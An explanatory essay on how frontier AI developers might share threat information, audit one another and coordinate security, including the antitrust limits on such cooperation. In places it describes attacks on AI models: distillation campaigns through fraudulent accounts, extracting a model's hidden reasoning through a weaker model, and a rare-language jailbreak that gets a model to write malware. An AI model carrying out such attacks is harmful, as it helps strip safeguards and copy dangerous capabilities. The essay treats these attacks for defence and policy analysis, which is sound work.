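# Collective security arrangements among frontier AI developers and their antitrust limits

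## What the companies would do together, and why the weakest one matters

A collective security arrangement is an agreement by which competing AI developers share, check or jointly run the measures that protect their systems. The companies here are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They compete for customers, staff and investment, and each guards its own systems.

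The most valuable thing a thief can take from an AI developer is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, notes that the weights are a single computer file, and that obtaining it is as good as having trained the model, without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, calls the weights a developer's "crown jewels". Know-how is harder to steal in full. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that it is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, although some of it can leak in one short conversation.

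Possible thieves of model weights range from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and states are the hardest to keep out. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though a leak is not necessarily a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is not very reassuring, since a state that stole weights would have every reason to keep it secret.

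If one company's model weights were stolen, the damage would extend beyond that company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a successful theft could erase years of a country's technological lead, and that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. Users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse. The developer loses that control once people hold the weights themselves, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes.

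Adversarial distillation is a slower way to copy a model's abilities that doesn't require access to its weights. Someone queries a rival's model on a large scale, against its terms, and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) warned that six China-based firms had run such campaigns against four competing developers' models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

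### One weak developer among three

If the leading models are near substitutes, a thief does not need any particular one. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem for this reason, since the social value of one developer's precautions falls sharply if the others do not match them. Google likewise expects the security levels in its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, to work only if the entire frontier field applies them.

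An example with invented figures shows how much the weakest member can matter. Suppose that over some period developers A and B each face a 5% chance that a state steals their weights, and developer C, which has the weakest defenses, faces a 40% chance. The chance that the state steals from none of them is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 54%, so the chance that it steals from at least one is about 46%.

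| Change | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 40% | 46% |
| C improves | 5% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| A halves its risk | 2.5% | 5% | 40% | 44% |
| A and B become perfectly secure | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

This result occurs because C has more risk to remove and each percentage point removed there has a larger effect on the total. Cutting C's risk by one point lowers the total by about 0.90 of a point (0.95 × 0.95), while cutting A's by one point lowers it by 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60), because in four cases out of ten the thief gets a model from C regardless of what A does. A could therefore spend heavily on its own defenses and barely change the total.

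The arithmetic assumes that the three risks are independent and that the three models are worth the same to the thief. Independence is doubtful. In July 2026 security researchers tried the same trick on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They fed a frontier model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* recounts. The researchers extracted the reasoning through the ordinary service and did not steal weights, but the test suggests that rivals can share a flaw. If the risks are linked in this way, C matters more. In the extreme case, where any attacker good enough to rob A or B could also rob C, the total risk equals C's 40%. Cutting C's risk to 10% then cuts the total to 10%, while halving A's risk leaves the total unchanged.

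Much the same holds if the thief gets only one attempt and knows which company is weakest. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post on why attackers might steal weights, Banerjee says an attacker might get only "one chance" because developers would tighten security so much after a theft, though he would not be surprised if there were many.

Displacement could offset some of this benefit, because a thief who finds C harder to steal from may try harder at A and B. If that doubled their risks to 10% each, the total risk after C's improvement would be about 27% instead of 19%, still well below 46%.

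This argument depends on the models being equally valuable, so the weakest member matters most when the models are close in capability. If C's model is a year behind, a state gains less by stealing it and will probably target A anyway, in which case money spent on protecting A may do more good.

A weak developer can also lower the standard others set for themselves. Under its framework, Google may accept a model's security as adequate if it is at least as good as that of other models with similar capabilities. This makes sense, because extra protection for one of several near-identical models achieves little. But it also gives A a reason to spend less on security if C neglects its own.

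### Four kinds of arrangement

What could A and B do about C? The options below run from the least demanding to the most.

**Sharing information.** Members send one another threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as a network address, a malware signature or a pattern of queries. They also share flaws they have found in their own models. In July 2026, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that followed one extraction pattern. It attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI later gave its findings to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic has said that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests to it through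 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Moonshot denied in July that it had built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. A warning from another member could let C recognize such a pattern on the first day instead of the twentieth. C would still need engineers free to act on the warning, and a list of suspicious accounts would not protect a badly guarded file of weights.

**Auditing one another.** In a mutual security audit, developers check one another's defenses or accept the findings of an assessor who does. A and B may not know that C is the weak one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Even a public commitment is little evidence that the defenses work. An audit would show C where its defenses fail and give A and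 B better evidence than C's own assurances. The closest precedent is a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's models, though these tests examined the models' behavior and not their security. The exercise also covered only publicly released models, and Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that this may have been because the companies feared that work on unreleased ones would draw regulators' attention. An audit would require C to expose its weaknesses to competitors, or at least to someone they trust.

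**Running defenses together.** Shared security operations are monitoring, testing or incident response that several developers staff or pay for jointly. C might lack measures like those Google lists for its "Security Level 2+": a dedicated team for insider threats, testers who imitate well-resourced attackers, active hunting for intruders and incident response around the clock. Joint operations could supply some of these even if C's own security staff is small, so they act on C's 40% more directly than a warning or an audit report does. They also require C to let outsiders into its systems, and if the connections between companies are badly designed, a thief who gets into C could use them to reach A. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an older talk, describes how Chinese attackers stole designs for a fighter aircraft by breaking into the less secure companies on the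 project and moving from there to others.

**Agreeing on common conduct** means that members bind themselves to act alike, for example by meeting a required security level before they train a more capable model, or by delaying a release until everyone's defenses are ready. This is the only one of the four that obliges C to improve. Google comes close to asking for it. For a model that could fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams, Google recommends a security level that may substantially hinder innovation, and says the whole frontier field must adopt it. Anthropic has gone further on delay. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, it said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

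Such promises depend on checking. RAND studied how to strengthen security practices across the AI industry, drawing on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. It identified four elements that such regimes need: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A, B and C could easily write the requirements into a voluntary pact, but it is less clear who would enforce them against C.

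In practice the categories overlap. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses a scheme in which each developer contracts with the same outside auditor to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Each developer also promises to pause certain research if the auditor reports that a competitor's model has failed, which makes the scheme an agreement on common conduct as well as an auditing arrangement.

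### Sharing with rivals and reporting to a government

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title. Information sharing is continuous and usually voluntary, and information flows in several directions, often before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority after a specific event that meets a set threshold. It normally goes one way, from company to government, and usually because a law, regulation or order requires it. Incident response is containing the damage and recovering from it.

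Giving information to a government agency can be either sharing or reporting. A developer that informally briefs an agency on a new threat is sharing. If C finds that someone has copied its weights and a statute requires it to notify a regulator within a fixed period, C is reporting, and A and B may learn nothing from the report. A near miss at C might fall below any legal threshold for reporting but still be something A and B need to know about.

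The Frontier Model Forum argues that the two channels should stay separate, because companies will tell one another less if joining a sharing group exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum represents companies that would bear those duties, so it has an interest in keeping the channels apart. Its argument is still plausible, because C has the most embarrassing facts to disclose and the most to lose by disclosing them.

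### Why competition law comes into it

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, exists to keep rival firms making their own decisions about what to sell, when and at what price. Courts and enforcers are suspicious of agreements among rivals, even those with a good stated purpose, because they can replace these separate decisions with a joint one. The four arrangements raise different degrees of concern. A learns nothing about C's business from a list of hostile network addresses. An audit might reveal C's costs, customers or release plans, which are competitively sensitive information, meaning facts that would help rivals stop competing. A required security level could shut out a small developer that cannot afford it, and a joint delay keeps a product from customers who want it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety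 work, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether it would strengthen the industry's largest players, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Good intentions are not a general defense to an antitrust claim. Felstead gives the example of developers that promise not to undercut one another on price so that each can keep paying for safety research. A US court could condemn that agreement under the per se rule, without weighing its benefits as it would under the rule of reason. Most security cooperation does not resemble price fixing, but Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can deter it. A company may decide that the expense, legal risk and reputational damage of an investigation outweigh the benefits of cooperating, even if it would probably win. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on what cooperation the law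 permits. How much the law holds companies back is harder to establish, because much of the evidence comes from their own statements and a developer may also stay away because it would rather not help a competitor.

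## Information sharing and analysis centers

Companies in other industries have shared threat indicators for more than 25 years, mostly through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). An ISAC serves firms in one industry, such as banks, hospitals or water utilities, and usually has its own staff to check and edit the threat information members send in. The US government has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025. In the meantime, members of the Frontier Model Forum share some information under their own agreement.

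### How a warning travels between members

Suppose developer A notices that an employee's laptop is sending a short message to the network address 203.0.113.7 every ten minutes. A's analysts conclude that malware on the laptop is requesting instructions from a server at that address. The address is now a threat indicator, and developers B and C want it before the same attacker reaches them.

A first removes details the others don't need, such as the employee's name and her project. It keeps the address, the time of the first message and a description of what the malware did. It then sends this record to the ISAC, whose staff know it came from A but can pass it on without A's name. In its own sharing system, CISA similarly needs a company's consent before it tells other federal agencies who supplied information. Anonymity works better in a large group, though. If the ISAC's only members were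 A, B and C, B would know that an unsigned report came from A or C, and one detail about the attack might reveal which.

The ISAC's analysts next decide whether the address is worth blocking. An attacker may have rented space on a server that also hosts hundreds of harmless websites, so blocking the address would also cut a member's staff off from those sites. The analysts compare the report with others, add what they know about the malware and say how confident they are. They may also set an expiry date for the warning, because attackers change servers often.

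They then attach a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which sets how widely recipients may share the information. TLP:RED limits it to the people who received it. TLP:AMBER lets them share it within their own organization and with clients who need it, and a stricter variant excludes clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR allows unlimited sharing. *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), a notice from WaterISAC, the water utilities' center, is labeled TLP:CLEAR. A's report would more likely be labeled TLP:AMBER. The label doesn't prevent leaks, so rivals who distrust one another may also want a contract.

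If the ISAC sent the warning only by email, someone at C would have to read it and type the address into C's systems. Most centers therefore also publish indicators in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard format with separate fields for the pattern to look for, the period when it is valid and the sender's confidence. A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), governs how computers request and deliver these records. C's software checks the ISAC's server for new records every few minutes, finds the address and loads it into C's firewall.

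Two days later an employee at C opens an infected attachment. The malware tries to reach 203.0.113.7 and the firewall blocks the connection. The warning has helped C, but malware is already running on one of its machines. Someone at C has to see the alert, isolate the machine and work out how the malware got in. C should also search its old records in case another machine contacted the address before the warning arrived. Software can block connections with little help, but the other steps need staff.

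### Where the model comes from

The US model dates from May 1998, when Bill Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 encouraged the private owners of critical infrastructure to set up a center to gather, analyze and share information about attacks. Companies owned most of the power, banking and telephone systems the government was worried about, so it could learn of attacks only if the companies reported them. The directive left the design to industry, and individual industries built their own centers instead of a single national one.

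The financial sector's center, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999 and now has thousands of member firms in dozens of countries. It is a nonprofit funded by its members and governed by a board of their executives. Dues rise with a firm's size, so a large bank pays far more than a small credit union. FS-ISAC employs its own analysts, so a credit union can benefit without discovering any threats itself. In effect, the big banks pay for some of the small ones' protection, and they have a reason to, since criminals who break into a small institution may use it to defraud its larger partners.

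An AI center could copy the governance more easily than the finances. Half a dozen frontier developers would have to share the cost of an analysis team, instead of thousands of firms, although each developer could pay much more than a credit union can. With so few members, the center would also depend more on each one's contributions, and the experience of a federal sharing system suggests that this dependence is a serious weakness.

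### What the evidence shows about sharing

CISA created that system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. Federal agencies, companies and foreign governments use the free service to exchange indicators in machine-readable form. AIS is not an ISAC, but ISACs participate in it and deliver indicators in much the same way. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG), CISA's parent department, has reviewed AIS five times. The yearly figures below come from the latest review, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The right-hand column also includes defensive measures, such as recommended ways to block an attack.

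| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | no figure |
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators shared through AIS depended heavily on one contributor at a time. In 2022 a federal participant that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing, and the total fell below a million. FedScoop reported that the participant had unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. The total recovered in 2024 mainly because of one new private participant, a cybersecurity platform that passes on what its customers contribute and that supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Between 2020 and 2024 the number of participants fell by 65% while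 the number of indicators fell by only 15%, so the volume of indicators is a poor measure of how many organizations take part. DHS OIG attributed the decline in participation partly to CISA not doing enough to recruit and keep participants.

A center for frontier developers would probably also depend heavily on its most capable members at first. If developer A's security team were much better than the others at finding attacks, A might produce most of the warnings, and developer C would lose most of the benefit if A left after a dispute.

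Sharing more indicators does not necessarily improve protection. DHS OIG (2022) looked at 2019 and 2020, when AIS was growing toward its peak, and found that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. It judged that quality "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. ExecutiveGov notes that one deficiency was a lack of context. If an address arrives with no explanation of who uses it, or for what, the recipient has to do the research, which is a nuisance for a large security team and may be too much for a small one.

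The companies that spoke to the inspector general for the 2025 review said AIS was useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 participants asked for feedback gave any, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. Organizations that had lost interest in AIS, or never had time to use it, were probably less likely to reply. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of its 105 participants in 2024. This overstates the cost per organization protected, because an ISAC counts as one participant and can forward indicators to all its members. These figures don't show whether the money is well spent, because they measure indicators sent, not attacks stopped.

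*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li et al., 2019), an academic study of threat indicators, compared 47 lists of suspicious network addresses and 8 lists of malware files. It measured, among other things, how much of each list was unique, how quickly the list picked up threats compared with the others, and how much known malicious activity it covered. Most lists had little in common. Even together, the lists missed most of the addresses that a separate monitoring system had caught scanning the internet.

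Expensive commercial services may not solve this. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors and found almost no overlap in their indicators. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they tracked, only 2.5% to 4.0% of indicators overlapped on average. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average a month behind the other.

Low overlap between indicator lists could be a good argument for sharing. If A and B each see a different small part of what attackers do, C learns much more from both than from either alone. But the lists would also differ if attackers used different servers against different targets, which would make A's indicators useless to C. The explanation depends on the attacker. A criminal gang that sends the same malware to thousands of companies will probably reuse its servers, while a state that badly wants C's weights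 can set up servers for that operation alone. Information about adversarial distillation seems better suited to sharing, because the US government found the same six firms querying several developers' models, and a firm that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts has some reason to reuse its methods.

*Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community of more than 4,000 members that published a free list of malicious domains (website names) during the pandemic. The coalition mostly collected domains that were already in existing sources, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of the domains on its list were related to COVID-19. Part of the problem was that the coalition relied on existing security tools to confirm that a domain was malicious, which kept false alarms low but also filtered out many of the domains that members had submitted. The few pandemic-related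 domains on the list were much more likely to be new. Existing detection systems had already identified only 25.1% of them when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% for the list as a whole.

This is moderately encouraging for a center limited to frontier developers. These developers face some unusual attacks, such as attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, that a general-purpose list would probably miss. It also suggests that such a center should be willing to pass on a member's warning before anyone else has confirmed it, even if this causes some false alarms. The comparison is loose, though, because a public list of domains differs a lot from confidential reports among a few rivals. Like the earlier studies, this one doesn't show how much a shared list helps a small organization, which might not act on even an excellent warning.

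### Can weak members act on a warning?

Some members of existing centers have very few security staff. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, and a significant percentage of local governments report having fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). The pilot will test whether OpenAI's technology can help these governments find their security weaknesses and choose which to fix first. Some federal agencies have needed help too. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes agreements between CISA and 15 threat intelligence companies meant to make CISA's information-sharing tool accessible to agencies with technical difficulties.

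Staff time is scarce even at organizations that can afford commercial intelligence. Bouwman and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services and found that they cared less about how many threats a service covered than about whether it saved their analysts time. A center might therefore help C more by sending it ten warnings a week with clear instructions than by sending it ten thousand bare addresses.

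A frontier developer is nonetheless in a much better position than a small town. C probably employs excellent engineers, and if its security is weak, that is probably because they are assigned to other work. Sharing information doesn't force C to reassign them, but it may help C's security chief, who can tell management that an attacker got into A last week by a route still open at C.

### From the JCDC playbook to a planned AI-ISAC

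CISA published guidance on sharing information about AI threats before the government proposed a dedicated center. On January 14, 2025, CISA (2025) released the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how AI providers, developers and adopters can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities. It includes a checklist of what to send and a list of what CISA might do with the information. It grew out of two tabletop exercises in which participants practiced responding to AI security incidents, as ExecutiveGov describes.

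The playbook's scope suits C's problem fairly well, because it covers attacks on AI systems. But it explains how to use an existing partnership, and following it is voluntary. It also depends on CISA having the staff to receive reports and act on them. In February 2026, CISA was working to rebuild its depleted staff, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, so its job would be much broader than protecting frontier developers. AI companies would exchange threat information there, but the plan also describes sharing with all critical infrastructure sectors,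 and federal agencies could use the center's findings to warn a hospital about AI-written phishing emails or autonomous malware. An indicator from A about an attempt to steal its weights would fit within this remit, but it would compete for attention with many other threats.

Progress has been slow. On February 3, 2026, CISA official Nick Andersen described an "ongoing policy dialogue" about the center, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. A draft memo with several options was circulating among agencies, and he knew of no launch date. Andersen gave two competing reasons for care. The government did not want to duplicate groups companies already had, but it also wanted a center good enough that the industry would not feel the need to build a separate one later. In March, the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the center as something the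 plan called for. The government does not appear to have opened it since.

The name can cause confusion because a private body, separate from the federal center in the Action Plan, has called itself the AI-ISAC since October 2025. Its headquarters are at an association of sharing organizations at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, according to a press release, EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

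### Gold Eagle and flaws in other people's software

The government moved faster on software flaws. AI models have become very good at finding them, and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code cannot keep up with the reports. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. As National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explains, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for such flaws in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

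If an AI model finds a flaw in a free software library that thousands of hospitals and banks use, anyone may report it through VINCE, a reporting platform Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helps run. The clearinghouse is supposed to remove duplicate reports, confirm that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. Engineers from government and industry then help fix it, and the clearinghouse announces the fix to organizations that need it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse cannot order a company to repair anything.

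Frontier developers mostly take part in Gold Eagle by supplying the tools that find flaws. A White House official said that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help look for them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. C, like any other company, would benefit if its systems ran the repaired library. But the program's stated purpose doesn't include warning C that someone who has just attacked A is now trying to steal C's weights.

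Gold Eagle is operating, at least as a place to send reports. The White House (2026) said at the launch that it had already begun to take in and prioritize flaws. A month later CISA described it more modestly, as a software capability for taking in, validating and removing duplicates from AI-assisted reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, CISA calls it a supplement to existing programs, and VINCE remains the agency's main tool for coordinating repairs. CERT/CC's notice *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* said that CISA would open a successor to VINCE on September 17 and require it for all reports to the agency after November 17.

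Gold Eagle's benefits are less clear. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the vulnerability disclosure expert Katie Moussouris said that the coordination center lacked funding for enough analysts to handle a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the security company Corridor, saw no need for the program because private groups were already doing the work well. Moussouris thought it could be valuable if the government ran it well, but wanted a baseline set immediately so that people could later tell whether it had helped.

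She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target, since a thief who breaks in gets them all at once. The same objection applies to an AI-ISAC. A thief could do little harm with a list of hostile network addresses, but could do more with detailed reports of how attackers got into A, B and C, so a center should probably hold as little of that detail as it can.

An industry proposal comes closer to covering what goes wrong at AI developers. On August 4, 2026, a group of more than 120 organizations brought together by Nvidia published plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses, and no single vendor could control the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SAFE focuses mainly on AI agents that get into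 systems they should not have reached. These failures often leave no flaw to repair and no address to block, so they fit poorly into both Gold Eagle and the usual ISAC feed. SAFE was still a draft in August, and its backers were asking for help writing its rules.

By autumn, the federal government was still working on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Trump's AI task force discussed progress on the standards at a meeting on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Much of this sharing, including Gold Eagle's, relies on a 2015 law that was due to expire in December.

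## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

The federal AI-ISAC is still a plan, but the six developers that make up the Frontier Model Forum already exchange warnings under a private agreement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the nonprofit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's *Publications* page listed no newer members as of September 2026. Membership fees fund the Forum, and members' representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to its *Our mission* page. The companies sharing information therefore also control what the public learns about the sharing.

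All six members signed the agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. Until then it had mostly arranged briefings on work that members had published anyway, such as several jailbreaks Anthropic had found. A jailbreak is a repeatable way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

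### What members share and how they may use it

The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in the material a model learns from).
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can pass on the names of suspected attackers, their methods and threat indicators such as the network address in the earlier example.
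- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon. If developer A discovers such an ability while testing a new model, it can tell developers B and C, whose next models may soon have it too.

A warning about capabilities may be the hardest of these to send, because competitors would learn something from it about A's unreleased product.

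The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, arguing that a narrow agreement brings together the teams who can fix a problem and spares them reports they can't use. This is consistent with AIS, whose recipients often got indicators without enough context to act on them.

A company that tells competitors about a flaw in its product gives them something they could use against it, so the agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum published a list of nine permitted uses in May 2026:

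- detecting threats
- developing safer models
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing internal safety policies
- monitoring for misuse or intrusion
- finding weaknesses in the recipient's own systems

Most of the descriptions add a restriction such as "for safety and security purposes only".

Suppose A discovers that its model will write malware if the request is in a rare language, and shares this jailbreak with B and C. C's engineers find that their model has the same flaw. They change C's filter so that it translates requests before classifying them, and they add a few hundred similar requests to the tests every new C model must pass. The agreement allows the new filter as an improvement to safeguards and the new tests as model evaluation.

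Now suppose that C's model already resists the jailbreak. C's sales team, competing with A for a bank's contract, prepares a slide showing that A's model writes the malware and C's refuses. Even if the slide is accurate and the bank is glad to see it, C would be breaking the agreement, because winning a customer is not among the nine uses. A would then have little reason to report the next jailbreak.

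Some cases are less clear. If C's researchers published a comparison of how well several models resist the jailbreak, they could call it safety research, and A might lose the bank anyway. C might also have found the jailbreak independently a week earlier, and then A would struggle to show where C's sales team got it. The Forum's brief doesn't explain who checks that members respect the limits or what happens to a member that ignores them. The agreement may settle these points, but the Forum has not published its text.

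### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used shared information to prepare guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Dual-use prompts are requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a toxin damages cells. In May the Forum claimed that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

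This account comes from the Forum itself, which has not said how many warnings members exchanged, how many of the six sent any, or which safeguards improved as a result. No one outside the Forum appears to have measured the effect. In May the Forum promised more lessons over the coming months, but its list of publications in September contained no later report on the subject.

Some secrecy makes sense, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Counts of each member's contributions would reveal much less, and they would show whether sharing depends mostly on one member, as AIS depended mostly on one contributor at a time.

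Outsiders can, however, test the models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the research organization FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. If developers are learning from one another's jailbreaks, repeated tests should show the cost of jailbreaking the weakest model rising toward that of the others. That would be only weak evidence that the agreement works, because a developer can also improve its safeguards on its own.

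### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The best-documented use of the Forum concerns adversarial distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with the model (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
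|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request data led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, image understanding | Request data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Request data and infrastructure, with timing that fit its public product plans |

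Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The three campaigns averaged nearly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. The requests could look innocent too. One typical request asked the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the same day, explains that each of the common methods also has harmless uses. An honest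 researcher may ask a model to explain its reasoning or grade another model's answers, and a distiller does the same to collect training material.

Developers can spot such a campaign more easily if they compare what they see. Suppose a reseller has 12,000 accounts at developer A, 7,500 at B and 500 at C. C may notice nothing odd about its 500, but A has many more to study and finds that the accounts share a few payment cards and send requests in synchronized bursts. If A describes this pattern to C, C can search for it. In some of Anthropic's investigations, industry partners confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also said it was sending technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, though it did not say whether it shared any of them through the Forum.

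The speed of a warning also matters. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning that takes a week to reach C may describe a campaign that has already changed.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to help detect distillation. The full story, which Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied mainly on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The story did not describe Amazon, Meta or Microsoft as taking part. Amazon and Microsoft would be useful participants because they sell other developers' models through their cloud services and might see part of a distillation campaign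 that the developer misses.

Bloomberg's sources also said that the sharing was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law let companies share, and said that clarity about distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). By October the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Antitrust law governs whether rivals may exchange lists of banned accounts, and the companies' mixed motives make the question harder. A distilled model may lack the original's safeguards and can also undercut it on price, so a company that helps a rival block a distiller both makes dangerous abilities harder to copy and protects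 its own sales. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials have estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

These commercial losses probably make distillation the easiest subject for rivals to cooperate on. Each developer loses money if someone distills similar abilities from a competitor's model, so A has a selfish reason to warn C.

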